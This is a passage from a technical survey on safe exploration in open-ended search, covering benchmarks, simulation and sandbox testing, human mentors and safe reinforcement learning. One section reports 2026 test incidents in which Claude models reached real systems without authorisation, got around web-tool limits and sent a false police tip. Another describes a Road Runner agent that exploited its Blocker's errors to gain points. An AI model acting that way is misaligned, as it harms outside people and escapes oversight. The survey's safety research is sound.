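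2. Give every method the same ten crash-free seeds, the same sensor readings and the same 10,000 trials. Do not allow a random first generation.
3. Divide the floor into cells and count how many different cells the robot has ended up in before the first crash. This is the method's novelty score for the run.
4. Let the run continue after the first crash, to count later ones separately.
5. Afterwards, run the discarded children in the simulator as well. This shows what share of the children was dangerous, how many of these the screen missed, and how many safe children it rejected.
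6. Repeat with different random numbers, and report the share of runs without a crash along with the average number of crashes.

The last step takes more runs than researchers usually do. Twenty runs without a crash show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk of a crash in each run is below 14%. Showing that the risk is below 1% takes 299 runs without a crash.

The results also need baselines. Plain novelty search shows how dangerous the room is, and novelty search with smaller mutations shows how much safety is possible without a screen. Violation avoidance is a simple screen that a new method should beat. A method that only repeats its seeds never crashes but finds nothing new, so the crash count alone is not enough. A search that first tests every child in a copy of the simulator has a perfect screen, and comparing its novelty score with those of the other methods shows how much novelty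 they lose through caution.

For the forbidden-niche benchmark, the experimenter replaces the room with the image classifier and sets two thresholds, one for success in a desirable niche and one for failure in a forbidden niche. The main measure is the share of desirable niches that the search fills before its first failure. The baselines should include a MAP-Elites search that only excludes forbidden images from its archive, to show how often an unscreened search produces them. The experimenter should also vary the lists of desirable and forbidden niches, because keeping out of "rifle" while filling "lighthouse" may be easy, but a search that has to fill "revolver" will probably produce many children close to the forbidden niche.

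## Testing in simulation or a sandbox first

A screen has to predict from past trials which new candidates are dangerous. A user can avoid some of that prediction by making the first evaluation harmless. The search tries every candidate somewhere it can do no lasting damage, and only those that pass go on to the real robot, patient or computer network.

### Simulators, learned predictors and sandboxes

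A simulator is a program that calculates what a candidate would do from rules and measurements people have written down, such as the laws of motion and the weight of a robot's legs. It cannot test anything they left out. If a simulator of a walking robot ignores motor temperature, a gait that burns out the motors can look excellent, and rerunning the simulation will not reveal the problem.

A learned predictor, such as the neural networks in RF-QD, infers the rules from past trials. It can capture effects that nobody thought to write down, but its predictions are unreliable for candidates unlike those in its data. Someone also has to collect the data, often through real trials.

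Testing in a sandbox means running the real candidate with its effects confined, so nobody has to model it. A programmer might run unknown software on an isolated machine that holds nothing of value, or an engineer might hang a walking robot from a harness so that it cannot fall. The candidate's behaviour without the confinement, on real files, among real people or on a real staircase, remains untested. The user also has to be sure that the confinement holds.

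If the sandbox contains the effects of every candidate, no candidate is catastrophic inside it, so the search can try anything, including candidates it would have to avoid in the real world.

### Crossing a gap in simulation

In the earlier dial example, a search on the real robot could not reach the safe settings from 5 to 8 because catastrophic settings lay between them and the first seed. A search in simulation can break the simulated robot at setting 4 and continue. It might then propose setting 6.5 as a second seed for the search on the real robot.

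Whether that seed is really safe depends on the simulator's error. Let $\hat s(x)$ be the simulated safety score and $\Delta(x)=s(x)-\hat s(x)$ the amount by which the true score differs from it. Suppose this error changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. After one exact real trial at $x_1$, we know that

$$s(x)\ \ge\ \hat s(x)+\Delta(x_1)-M\,d(x,x_1).$$

This applies the Lipschitz rule to the simulator's error instead of the score itself. Suppose the seed at setting 0 scores 2.1 in simulation and 2 in the real trial, an error of −0.1. If the error changes by at most 0.1 per unit, it is no lower than −0.75 at setting 6.5. A simulated score of 0.8 there guarantees a true score of at least 0.05, so the robot can safely try the setting. If the error could change by 0.2 per unit, the guaranteed score would be only −0.6, and the robot would not be allowed to try it.

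A safe search provably cannot leave its reachable safe set, and this remains true with a simulator. The simulator enlarges the set by adding an assumption about structure, which the user needs a reason to believe. Real trials near the seed show only how accurate the simulator is near the seed. If it ignores motor heat, for example, its error may be close to zero for gentle gaits and then increase sharply for vigorous ones.

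### Millions of simulated gaits and a few real trials

Cully, Clune and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in robotics in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). They wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage, such as a lost leg, without having to diagnose it.

A gait for this robot consists of 36 numbers that control its joints. Cully and colleagues described each gait by the share of time that each of the robot's six legs touches the ground, with five possible values per leg, which makes $5^6=15{,}625$ niches. A search in simulation found gaits for about 13,000 of these niches and kept the fastest one in each. The search took millions of simulated trials, but each robot design needs only one such search.

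The simulated speeds are those of an intact robot, so damage makes many of them wrong. The robot corrects them as follows:

1. A Gaussian process starts with the simulated speed of every gait and treats these predictions as uncertain.
2. The robot picks a gait that is likely to be fast or whose speed is very uncertain, tries it and measures its speed.
3. The model corrects its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones.
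4. The robot repeats this until a gait it has tried is faster than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

Suppose a gait has a simulated speed of 0.30 metres per second, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.10. A similar gait has a simulated speed of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.8 with the first, so its predicted speed falls to $0.28-0.8\times0.20=0.12$. One trial can therefore rule out a family of gaits, such as those that rely on a missing leg.

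The table compares the median speeds of the resulting gaits with those of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second:

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

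The undamaged robot needed a median of three physical trials. Across the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the median was eight trials, or about a minute. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser that searched the 36 numbers directly found no working controller.

The method's main safety advantage is that it needs few real trials. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per trial, eight trials would carry a total risk of about 0.8%. But the method does not make each trial safer. It has no safety score, and it sometimes picks a gait because the gait's speed is uncertain. SafeAPT, described in the previous section, adds safety scores from simulation and corrects them in the same way.

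### The gap between simulation and reality

We can treat simulation as a screen with a miss rate. In the earlier search with 100,000 children, a screen with a 1% miss rate let about 50 catastrophic ones through. These make up about 1 in 1,900 of the children that pass, so if the user runs 20 passing children chosen at random, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is about 1%.

But a search picks its finalists for performance, not at random, and some perform well only because they exploit an error in the simulator. A gait might be fast because the simulated feet never slip. Novelty search has the same problem, because a behaviour that only a simulator error makes possible can also count as novel. If this selection makes each finalist ten times as likely to be catastrophic, the risk over 20 real trials rises to about 10%.

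Measuring this effect on real machines is laborious because, as Ecoffet and colleagues point out, researchers need a physical robot, a simulation of it and a physical copy of the simulated surroundings. Some open-ended systems make this harder by involving many robots at once or by evolving their own obstacle courses, which someone would have to build by hand.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using a second, more accurate simulator as a stand-in for reality. The search runs in the cruder simulator, and researchers then transfer what it produces to the more accurate one and see what fails. Their example is POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them. A researcher could change some physical constants in POET's simulation or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics engine. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully represent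 transfer to the real world.

The proposal would make misses easy to count without damaging a robot, because a miss would be a candidate that passes in the first simulator and crashes in the second. The 299 failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 1% are much more practical to run on a computer than on a robot. The count would also show whether a method such as Cully and colleagues' correction reduces misses.

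But the test cannot reveal errors that the two simulators share. If neither includes motor heat, both will classify an overheating gait as safe. Changing the constants shows whether a candidate depends on exact values for friction or weight, and a different physics engine may also expose effects that the first one left out. Neither method measures the miss rate for a real robot, so the user still needs a cautious first real trial.

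### Running programs and AI agents in a sandbox

Evaluating candidates that are programs or AI agents means running them. No general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do without running it. However, the sandboxed program can be an exact copy of the one that would run outside, so only its surroundings are artificial.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used isolated sandboxes both to let coding agents rewrite their own code and to test the agents. The sandboxes had strict limits on time and computing resources, and the agents had limited network access and could not modify the host machine. Each run started from one agent and produced 80 more, and the run on one of the two benchmarks took about two weeks.

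As another precaution, Zhang and colleagues let the agents edit their own code but not the procedure that selected parents and maintained the archive. They monitored the changes and kept a complete record of them so that they could trace a problem to its origin and return to an earlier version. They did not use any of the agents for real software development.

All these measures confine an agent or help people investigate it afterwards. None of them predicts, before a new agent runs, whether it is dangerous. A first test on ten tasks removes agents that can no longer edit code, but only by running them.

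Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. The agents are not independent, since each inherits most of its code from its parent. Even if they were, 80 harmless agents would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3.7% of such agents are harmful. The benchmarks measure coding ability, so Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could amplify problems that the benchmarks do not capture. The agents used language models from 2024 and early 2025, which were much less capable than current ones.

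A sandbox test also applies only to the version that ran in it. An agent that keeps changing itself after release may drift from the behaviour that passed. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools during real work, so a user would have to keep it confined for as long as it runs.

### Test runs that reached real websites

In 2026, several tests of AI agents affected outside computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. The same outside partner built all four tests.

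The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, but that scan missed a set of runs with internet access. The fourth incident happened in January but was not discovered until August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. Claude Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models, and had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

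Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less severe cases. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted data, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and it notified each agency.

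One of these cases resembles an open-ended search. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been generating example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then performing them. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A user who lets a system generate its own tasks does not know in advance what it will try, and cannot withdraw a form once the system has submitted it.

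Many of the tasks in the October report were ambiguous or impossible, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Anthropic has observed that models given impossible tasks may resort to unwanted strategies to complete them. An open-ended search system that generates its own tasks will probably generate some impossible ones.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring can stop such behaviour. It had previously done this only for some of the riskiest cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another measure, a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

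The classifier screens actions one at a time, so over millions of actions even a low miss rate lets some dangerous ones through. Disconnecting the network protects outside systems without anyone having to recognise a dangerous action, but the test then no longer shows how an agent behaves on the live web. A user can put copies of websites inside the sandbox, but these copies are simulations and also differ from the real sites.

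Anthropic found no model that had broken through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources in evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox tooling. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. These findings and the four earlier incidents suggest that users should check a sandbox's setup at least as carefully as its strength. A simple check is to run a harmless program inside the sandbox before each search and have it try to contact an outside address. If the program succeeds, the search should not start.

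### When the result itself is dangerous

Confinement protects the world from what a candidate does during its trial, but sometimes the harm comes from the knowledge or object the search produces. Suppose a search designs molecules and a computer model predicts how toxic each one is. The evaluation harms nobody, but a list of the most toxic molecules could help someone make a poison. Similarly, a program that breaks into a common type of server endangers anyone who operates one, even if the program has run only on an isolated machine.

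Ecoffet and colleagues raise this problem by comparing an imaginary society where scientists study whatever they like and share everything with one where a central agency controls their work and restricts what they share. The first may make and spread discoveries better kept secret, such as more effective biological or nuclear weapons, while the second may make little progress. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest learning from fields that already face this choice, including biodefence, where researchers have to decide which studies are responsible and how much to publish.

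The forbidden-niche benchmark captures part of the problem, because a forbidden discovery counts as a failure even if the search made it safely. The user therefore has to steer the search away from forbidden discoveries, by restricting the candidates it can generate or having a person review candidates before the search develops them further.

The records need protection too. Zhang and colleagues planned to publish the complete archive of their coding agents so that others could check and reproduce the work. Publishing the complete archive of a search for molecules would release every dangerous design found, including those the user had rejected as toxic.

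## Asking a human before an unfamiliar trial

A sandbox confines the effects of a trial, but some trials have to take place in the real world. Before such a trial, the system running the search can ask someone who may already know whether the candidate is safe. In the dial example from the earlier sections, if an engineer who knows the motor confirms that setting 6.5 is safe, the search has a second seed beyond the catastrophic gap without anyone having tried that setting.

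People can know that a trial is dangerous even if nobody has ever tried it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues point out in *Trial without Error* (2017) that chemists avoid certain chemicals that no human has ever been exposed to. The person or trusted system that answers the questions is called a mentor. A search has far more candidates than a mentor has time to review, so most of the research is about when to ask.

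### Blocking dangerous actions in video games

Saunders and colleagues tested human oversight on reinforcement learning agents that played three Atari video games. Their scheme works like this:

1. At every step, a human sees the game and the action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the human replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The system records each situation, the proposed action and whether the human blocked it.
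3. The researchers train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They first set it to block far too much, and then loosen it until the agent can learn the game.
4. The Blocker replaces the human and oversees the agent from then on.

The human phase took 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then worked for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Losing a video game harms nobody, so the researchers declared one outcome in each game catastrophic:

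| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, down from one per 200 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Even with a large penalty for each catastrophe, agents that nobody blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. A screen therefore has to stay in place for the whole run, even if the search seems to have learned what to avoid.

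Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain from dying. A death at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to block it. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

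The researchers then found labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. Correcting them took 20 minutes, and the retrained Blocker reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20. That still left about 100 deaths per million frames.

The Road Runner agent found the Blocker's errors because they earned it points. Novelty search would lead to such errors even without points to gain, because it favours unfamiliar behaviour, where a classifier is least reliable.

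The catastrophes in these tests were also easy to prevent at the last moment, so the human only had to recognize when one was about to happen. But in Pong, the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost, and the human would have to understand the game much better to block it.

### The cost of human attention

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ needed to train a Blocker as

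$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one catastrophic example in every 166 observations. Collecting 120 examples therefore took about 4.4 hours.

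The human has to spend more time when the agent behaves well. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, which would take a person at least a year to watch.

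One remedy they suggest is to have the agent deliberately seek out catastrophes early on, which it could learn to do in a simulation. Another is to call the human only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region, but the rule that triggers the call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Robotics researchers are still trying to reduce the human's workload. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to interrupt a robot, what to do instead and when to return control, and a human remains available to take over.

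### Why a few questions are not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how rarely an agent can afford to ask. At each step $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs,

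$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

which is the run-level confidence. Regret is the mentor's run-level confidence minus the agent's. If the mentor would get through the run with probability 0.999 and the regret is 0.01, the agent gets through with probability 0.989.

The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, because in reality we observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. We can apply the model to a search by treating the description of each new child as the input, with "run it" and "discard it" as the two actions.

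To reuse the mentor's answer on another input, the agent needs an assumption about how the inputs are related. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent takes the action the mentor chose for an input at distance $d$ from the current one, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most $L\,d$ from what the mentor's action for the current input would give. They call this local generalisation. It resembles the Lipschitz bound but concerns the mentor's answers.

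Even with this assumption, asking only a few questions is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero as runs get longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that on some problems the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof constructs such a problem:

1. Divide the inputs from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss decides which.
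2. Give the other action a small risk that is largest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. This satisfies local generalisation, yet an answer in one section reveals nothing about the next.
3. Make many more sections than the agent has questions. In most sections it then has to guess, and about half of its guesses are wrong.
4. Keep the number of sections well below the number of steps, so that each wrong guess is risky enough for the total to matter.

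With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and $L=1$, the wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000. Its chance of surviving the run is about $e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}=e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

### Asking when an input is far from earlier answers

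The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that it can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, and that a learner could pick it up from examples if mistakes were harmless. Their algorithm assigns a weight to each of a set of policies that approximates this class. One step goes like this:

1. With a fixed probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
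2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it would take.
3. Find the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If it is further away than a set distance, ask the mentor and store the answer.
4. If it is close enough, take the action.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance rule limits how much risk each departure adds.

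For inputs with $n$ dimensions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most about $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions at most about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Over a million steps, the bounds are:

| Input dimensions | Questions | Regret | Distance beyond which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 530,000 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
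| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

In a run of a million steps with one dimension, the agent asks on a tenth of the steps and is almost as safe as its mentor. With ten dimensions, it may ask on 72% of the steps, and the bound still allows its chance of catastrophe to exceed the mentor's by about 0.5. Reducing that excess to 0.01 would take a run of $10^{42}$ steps. At one minute per question, the 100,000 questions in the one-dimensional case take about 1,700 hours, and the 720,000 in the ten-dimensional case take 12,000 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work.

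These figures assume that the inputs stay within a region about one unit across, but a search for unfamiliar inputs keeps widening the region. The bound on the questions from step 3 grows with the $n$th power of the largest distance between inputs, so with ten dimensions, doubling that distance multiplies the bound by 1,024. The bound then far exceeds a million, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent can take any step without asking. A search could discard unfamiliar children instead of asking about them, but it would then find little that is new.

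The number of dimensions depends on how the user describes a candidate. SafeAPT's safety model for the hockey-playing arm, for example, used only two coordinates. If two coordinates are enough to judge a candidate's danger, the second row of the table applies.

In a short physical search, the mentor can check every candidate. The diversity search on a real four-legged robot described earlier ran about 600 evaluations, so spending a minute on each would take a person ten hours. Nobody could check the millions of candidates in a simulated search, but simulated trials do no harm.

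### When one mistake changes everything that follows

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and it is compared with the mentor on the same inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to environments where each action affects which situations come next and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. The agent should also earn a high reward in these environments.

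Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way to tell them apart beforehand. Many earlier definitions of success, including asymptotic optimality, count an agent in Hell as successful. Plaut and colleagues instead measure regret, the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of $T-1$, nearly the maximum.

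The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The proof splits its loss of reward into the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in those situations. Both are small if the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor for every assignment of risks that satisfies local generalisation. The total loss is at most $T+1$ times the agent's extra risk of catastrophe, summed over all steps.

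For a million steps in one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are about 32,000 questions and a total extra risk of 0.03. In ten dimensions, they are about 534,000 questions and a risk of 0.53. The bounds have fewer questions and slightly more risk than those in the 2024 version, but high-dimensional inputs remain about as difficult.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk rises sharply above 3 millimetres, a description based on size alone makes two very different cases look alike. They suggest giving the agent a set of data at the start so that it asks fewer questions.

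### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues, who proved the "destroyed or incapacitated" theorem, propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It assigns probabilities to possible environments and possible mentor policies. At each step, the more it expects to learn from letting the mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

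They prove that the probability of handing over falls to zero, because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that, in the long run, its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over on 6.7% of the steps. It earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps.

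Mentee has no overall guarantee of safety. It can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly infers from past experience that doing so is safe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this by making the agent pessimistic. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers rewards as low as $-L$ possible, where $L$ is large. After many good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, by its own estimate, a lot to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them.

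Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own choices never cause an event with a simple description before a mentor has caused it. This is a strong safety property if the mentors are safe, but it conflicts with the purpose of open-ended search, because a mentor has to produce every simply described novelty first.

The mentors also remain busy for a long time. In the schedule used for the proof, a random takeover starts at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ expresses how much the agent values future rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, around step one million, a takeover has a 1% chance of starting at each step and lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time.

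### Learned models of human judgement

A model that imitates human judgement can check many more candidates than a person. The Blocker is one such model, but it needs examples from each game. Language models have already learned a great deal about human judgement from text. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used them to decide which tasks were interesting enough for an agent to practise.

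One experiment in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring variations, such as collecting wood several times, and 1,023 tasks that were too difficult. The language model GPT-3 judged which tasks were boring, and the system reduced their sampling weight by a factor of 1,000. The agent learned 82 tasks, 14 of them interesting. With the same method but without GPT-3's judgments, it learned 55, 9 of them interesting.

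OMNI's judge rates how interesting a task is, not how dangerous it is. A user could ask a language model whether a candidate looks dangerous, but would have to give catastrophic candidates a weight of zero. OMNI can leave boring tasks a small weight because practising one occasionally does no harm.

Zhang and colleagues expect any such judge to show flaws once a system optimises against it. Training a task generator to produce whatever the judge rates as interesting might eventually make those ratings unreliable. They propose retraining the judge as often as necessary on people's evaluations of its output, and call this Open-Endedness with Human Feedback.

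Retraining works less well when the judge screens for danger, because people have to notice a wrongly approved catastrophic candidate before the trial, whereas they can correct a mistake about whether a task is interesting after the agent has practised it. They could review a sample of the approved candidates each day, but a sample will almost never contain an error that occurs twice in a million cases, the rate that the earlier search with 100,000 children required. A learned judge can therefore reduce the number of candidates that people need to examine, but it cannot safely make the final decision to run a trial.

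### When the mentor is wrong

The guarantees above compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent can meet them and still cause a catastrophe if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want high-stakes applications to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. In the earlier search with 100,000 children, a mentor who wrongly approved 1 in 1,000 of the catastrophic ones would let through about five.

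A second look can correct errors that come from inattention, like the wrong labels in Road Runner. Ignorance is a more serious problem for open-ended search, because the distance rule sends the mentor the candidates least like earlier ones, and the mentor may never have seen anything like them either. A second mentor helps only if the two have different blind spots, which is unlikely if both are engineers with the same training.

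Cohen and colleagues argue that a mentor can be safe without being able to recognise every danger. People may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is too complicated to occur to them. A mentor who acts therefore needs to know only one safe action, while a mentor who approves proposals has to recognise every dangerous one. In a search, the mentor would act by proposing the next candidate, so the search would find only what the mentor could think of.

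A search for new candidates therefore still needs mentors to judge proposals, and they should be free to answer "I don't know". The search can treat that answer as a refusal and try the candidate in a simulation or sandbox instead. If mentors give that answer often, the user should stop the real trials until they have learned more about the new candidates.

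## Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and what carries over

A mentor or a screen judges a candidate before its trial starts. Reinforcement learning adds the option of acting during the trial. It usually models the problem as a Markov decision process, in which an agent is always in some state, such as a robot's position and speed. The agent's policy sets its action, and the state and action together determine the next state, possibly with some randomness.

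A search for robot controllers fits this model if each candidate is a policy and a trial means running that policy for a while. SafeOpt uses only the scores a trial returns. But a bad controller might make a robot lean after two seconds and fall after four, which leaves two seconds for another controller to take over. A policy can also lead the robot to a place it cannot leave, a danger that this model represents but a damage score does not.

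### States with no way back

Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. This is rarely true for real machines. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot take off again. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore define safety as staying in returnable states, from which the agent can still get to a known safe state.

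The grid below shows a trap. The numbers are heights, and the robot starts at A1. It moves up, down, left or right. As in one of Moldovan and Abbeel's tests, it can step down any distance but climb only one level at a time.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The robot can step down from A2 into cell B2 without damage, but it can then only move back and forth between B2 and C2, because every cell around those two is at least two levels higher.

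We can find the trap by working backwards from home. The robot can reach A1 in one move from A2 or B1, so both are returnable. So is any cell from which it can reach A2 or B1 in one move, and so on. After five rounds we have found ten returnable cells, and further rounds add no more, which leaves out B2 and C2. If C3 had a height of 2 instead of 4, the robot could climb out through it, and both cells would be returnable. Whether B2 is a trap therefore depends on a cell that the robot may not have seen yet.

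Moldovan and Abbeel allow for such uncertainty. Suppose someone ends the exploration at an unannounced time $T$, when the agent is in state $S_T$. The exploration policy is safe at level $\alpha$ if there is one return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets home from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\big)\ge\alpha.$$

The agent needs a single return policy that accounts for its uncertainty about the environment. If the way home is either left or right and a wrong turn is fatal, a safe route exists in both cases, but the agent doesn't know which to take. Labelling individual states as safe or unsafe does not work, because the risk can depend on how often a policy visits a state.

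Deciding whether any policy meets this definition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time as problems grow. The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, as a journey home. Each stage has three gates, and each gate is open only if some unknown true-or-false variable has the right value. A way home is possible only if some set of values opens at least one gate at every stage, and 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether such a set exists.

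Moldovan and Abbeel calculate a lower bound on the robot's chance of return. Suppose the only way back crosses an unseen square that is passable with probability $p=0.8$. If it is impassable, trying again doesn't help. A model that averages over the possibilities treats each attempt as a new draw, so it wrongly predicts that the robot always gets back, after $1/0.8=1.25$ attempts on average. Their method subtracts a penalty of $2p(1-p)=0.32$ for each expected attempt, or 0.4 in total, from this predicted probability of 1, which gives a bound of 0.6. The bound is valid, but it implies a 0.4 risk of not returning, twice the true risk of 0.2.

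They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. The table shows how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in the entropy of its height map:

| Safety level | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety rule | 3,214 |

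The rover without a safety rule learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. With the rule, raising the safety level from 0.70 to 0.98 reduced the information the rover gathered by 79%, and at a level of 1 it could not explore at all. These levels apply to each time step, so a level of 0.98 gives far less than 98% confidence that the whole run is safe.

### Separating safety from movement

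Turchetta and colleagues made the problem easier in 2016 by assuming that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and has to learn only which states are safe. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, models the safety score with a Gaussian process. One round goes like this:

1. Mark every state that the lower confidence bounds and a Lipschitz bound show to be safe.
2. Keep a marked state only if the agent can step into it from the current safe set and can get back to that set through marked states.
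3. Among the states that might enlarge the safe set, choose the most uncertain one, travel there by the shortest safe path and measure the score.

Step 2 is the backward search from the grid example, which runs quickly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state on the agent's path is safe, and the agent explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, in a finite number of measurements.

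Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a Martian area of 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the simulated rover could enter but not leave. In 525 measurements it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. They also ran versions with parts missing:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No check for a way back | Soon reached a state with no safe path onward |
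| No check for steep slopes | Entered the crater and tried an unsafe move |
| Random exploration | Tried an unsafe move after some exploration |
| No preference for states that enlarge the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |

The first two failures show that the rover needs both checks. Like most SafeOpt experiments, the rover experiment used a constant confidence multiplier, so the guarantee for the whole run does not apply to it.

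### Stopping an uncertain trial in time

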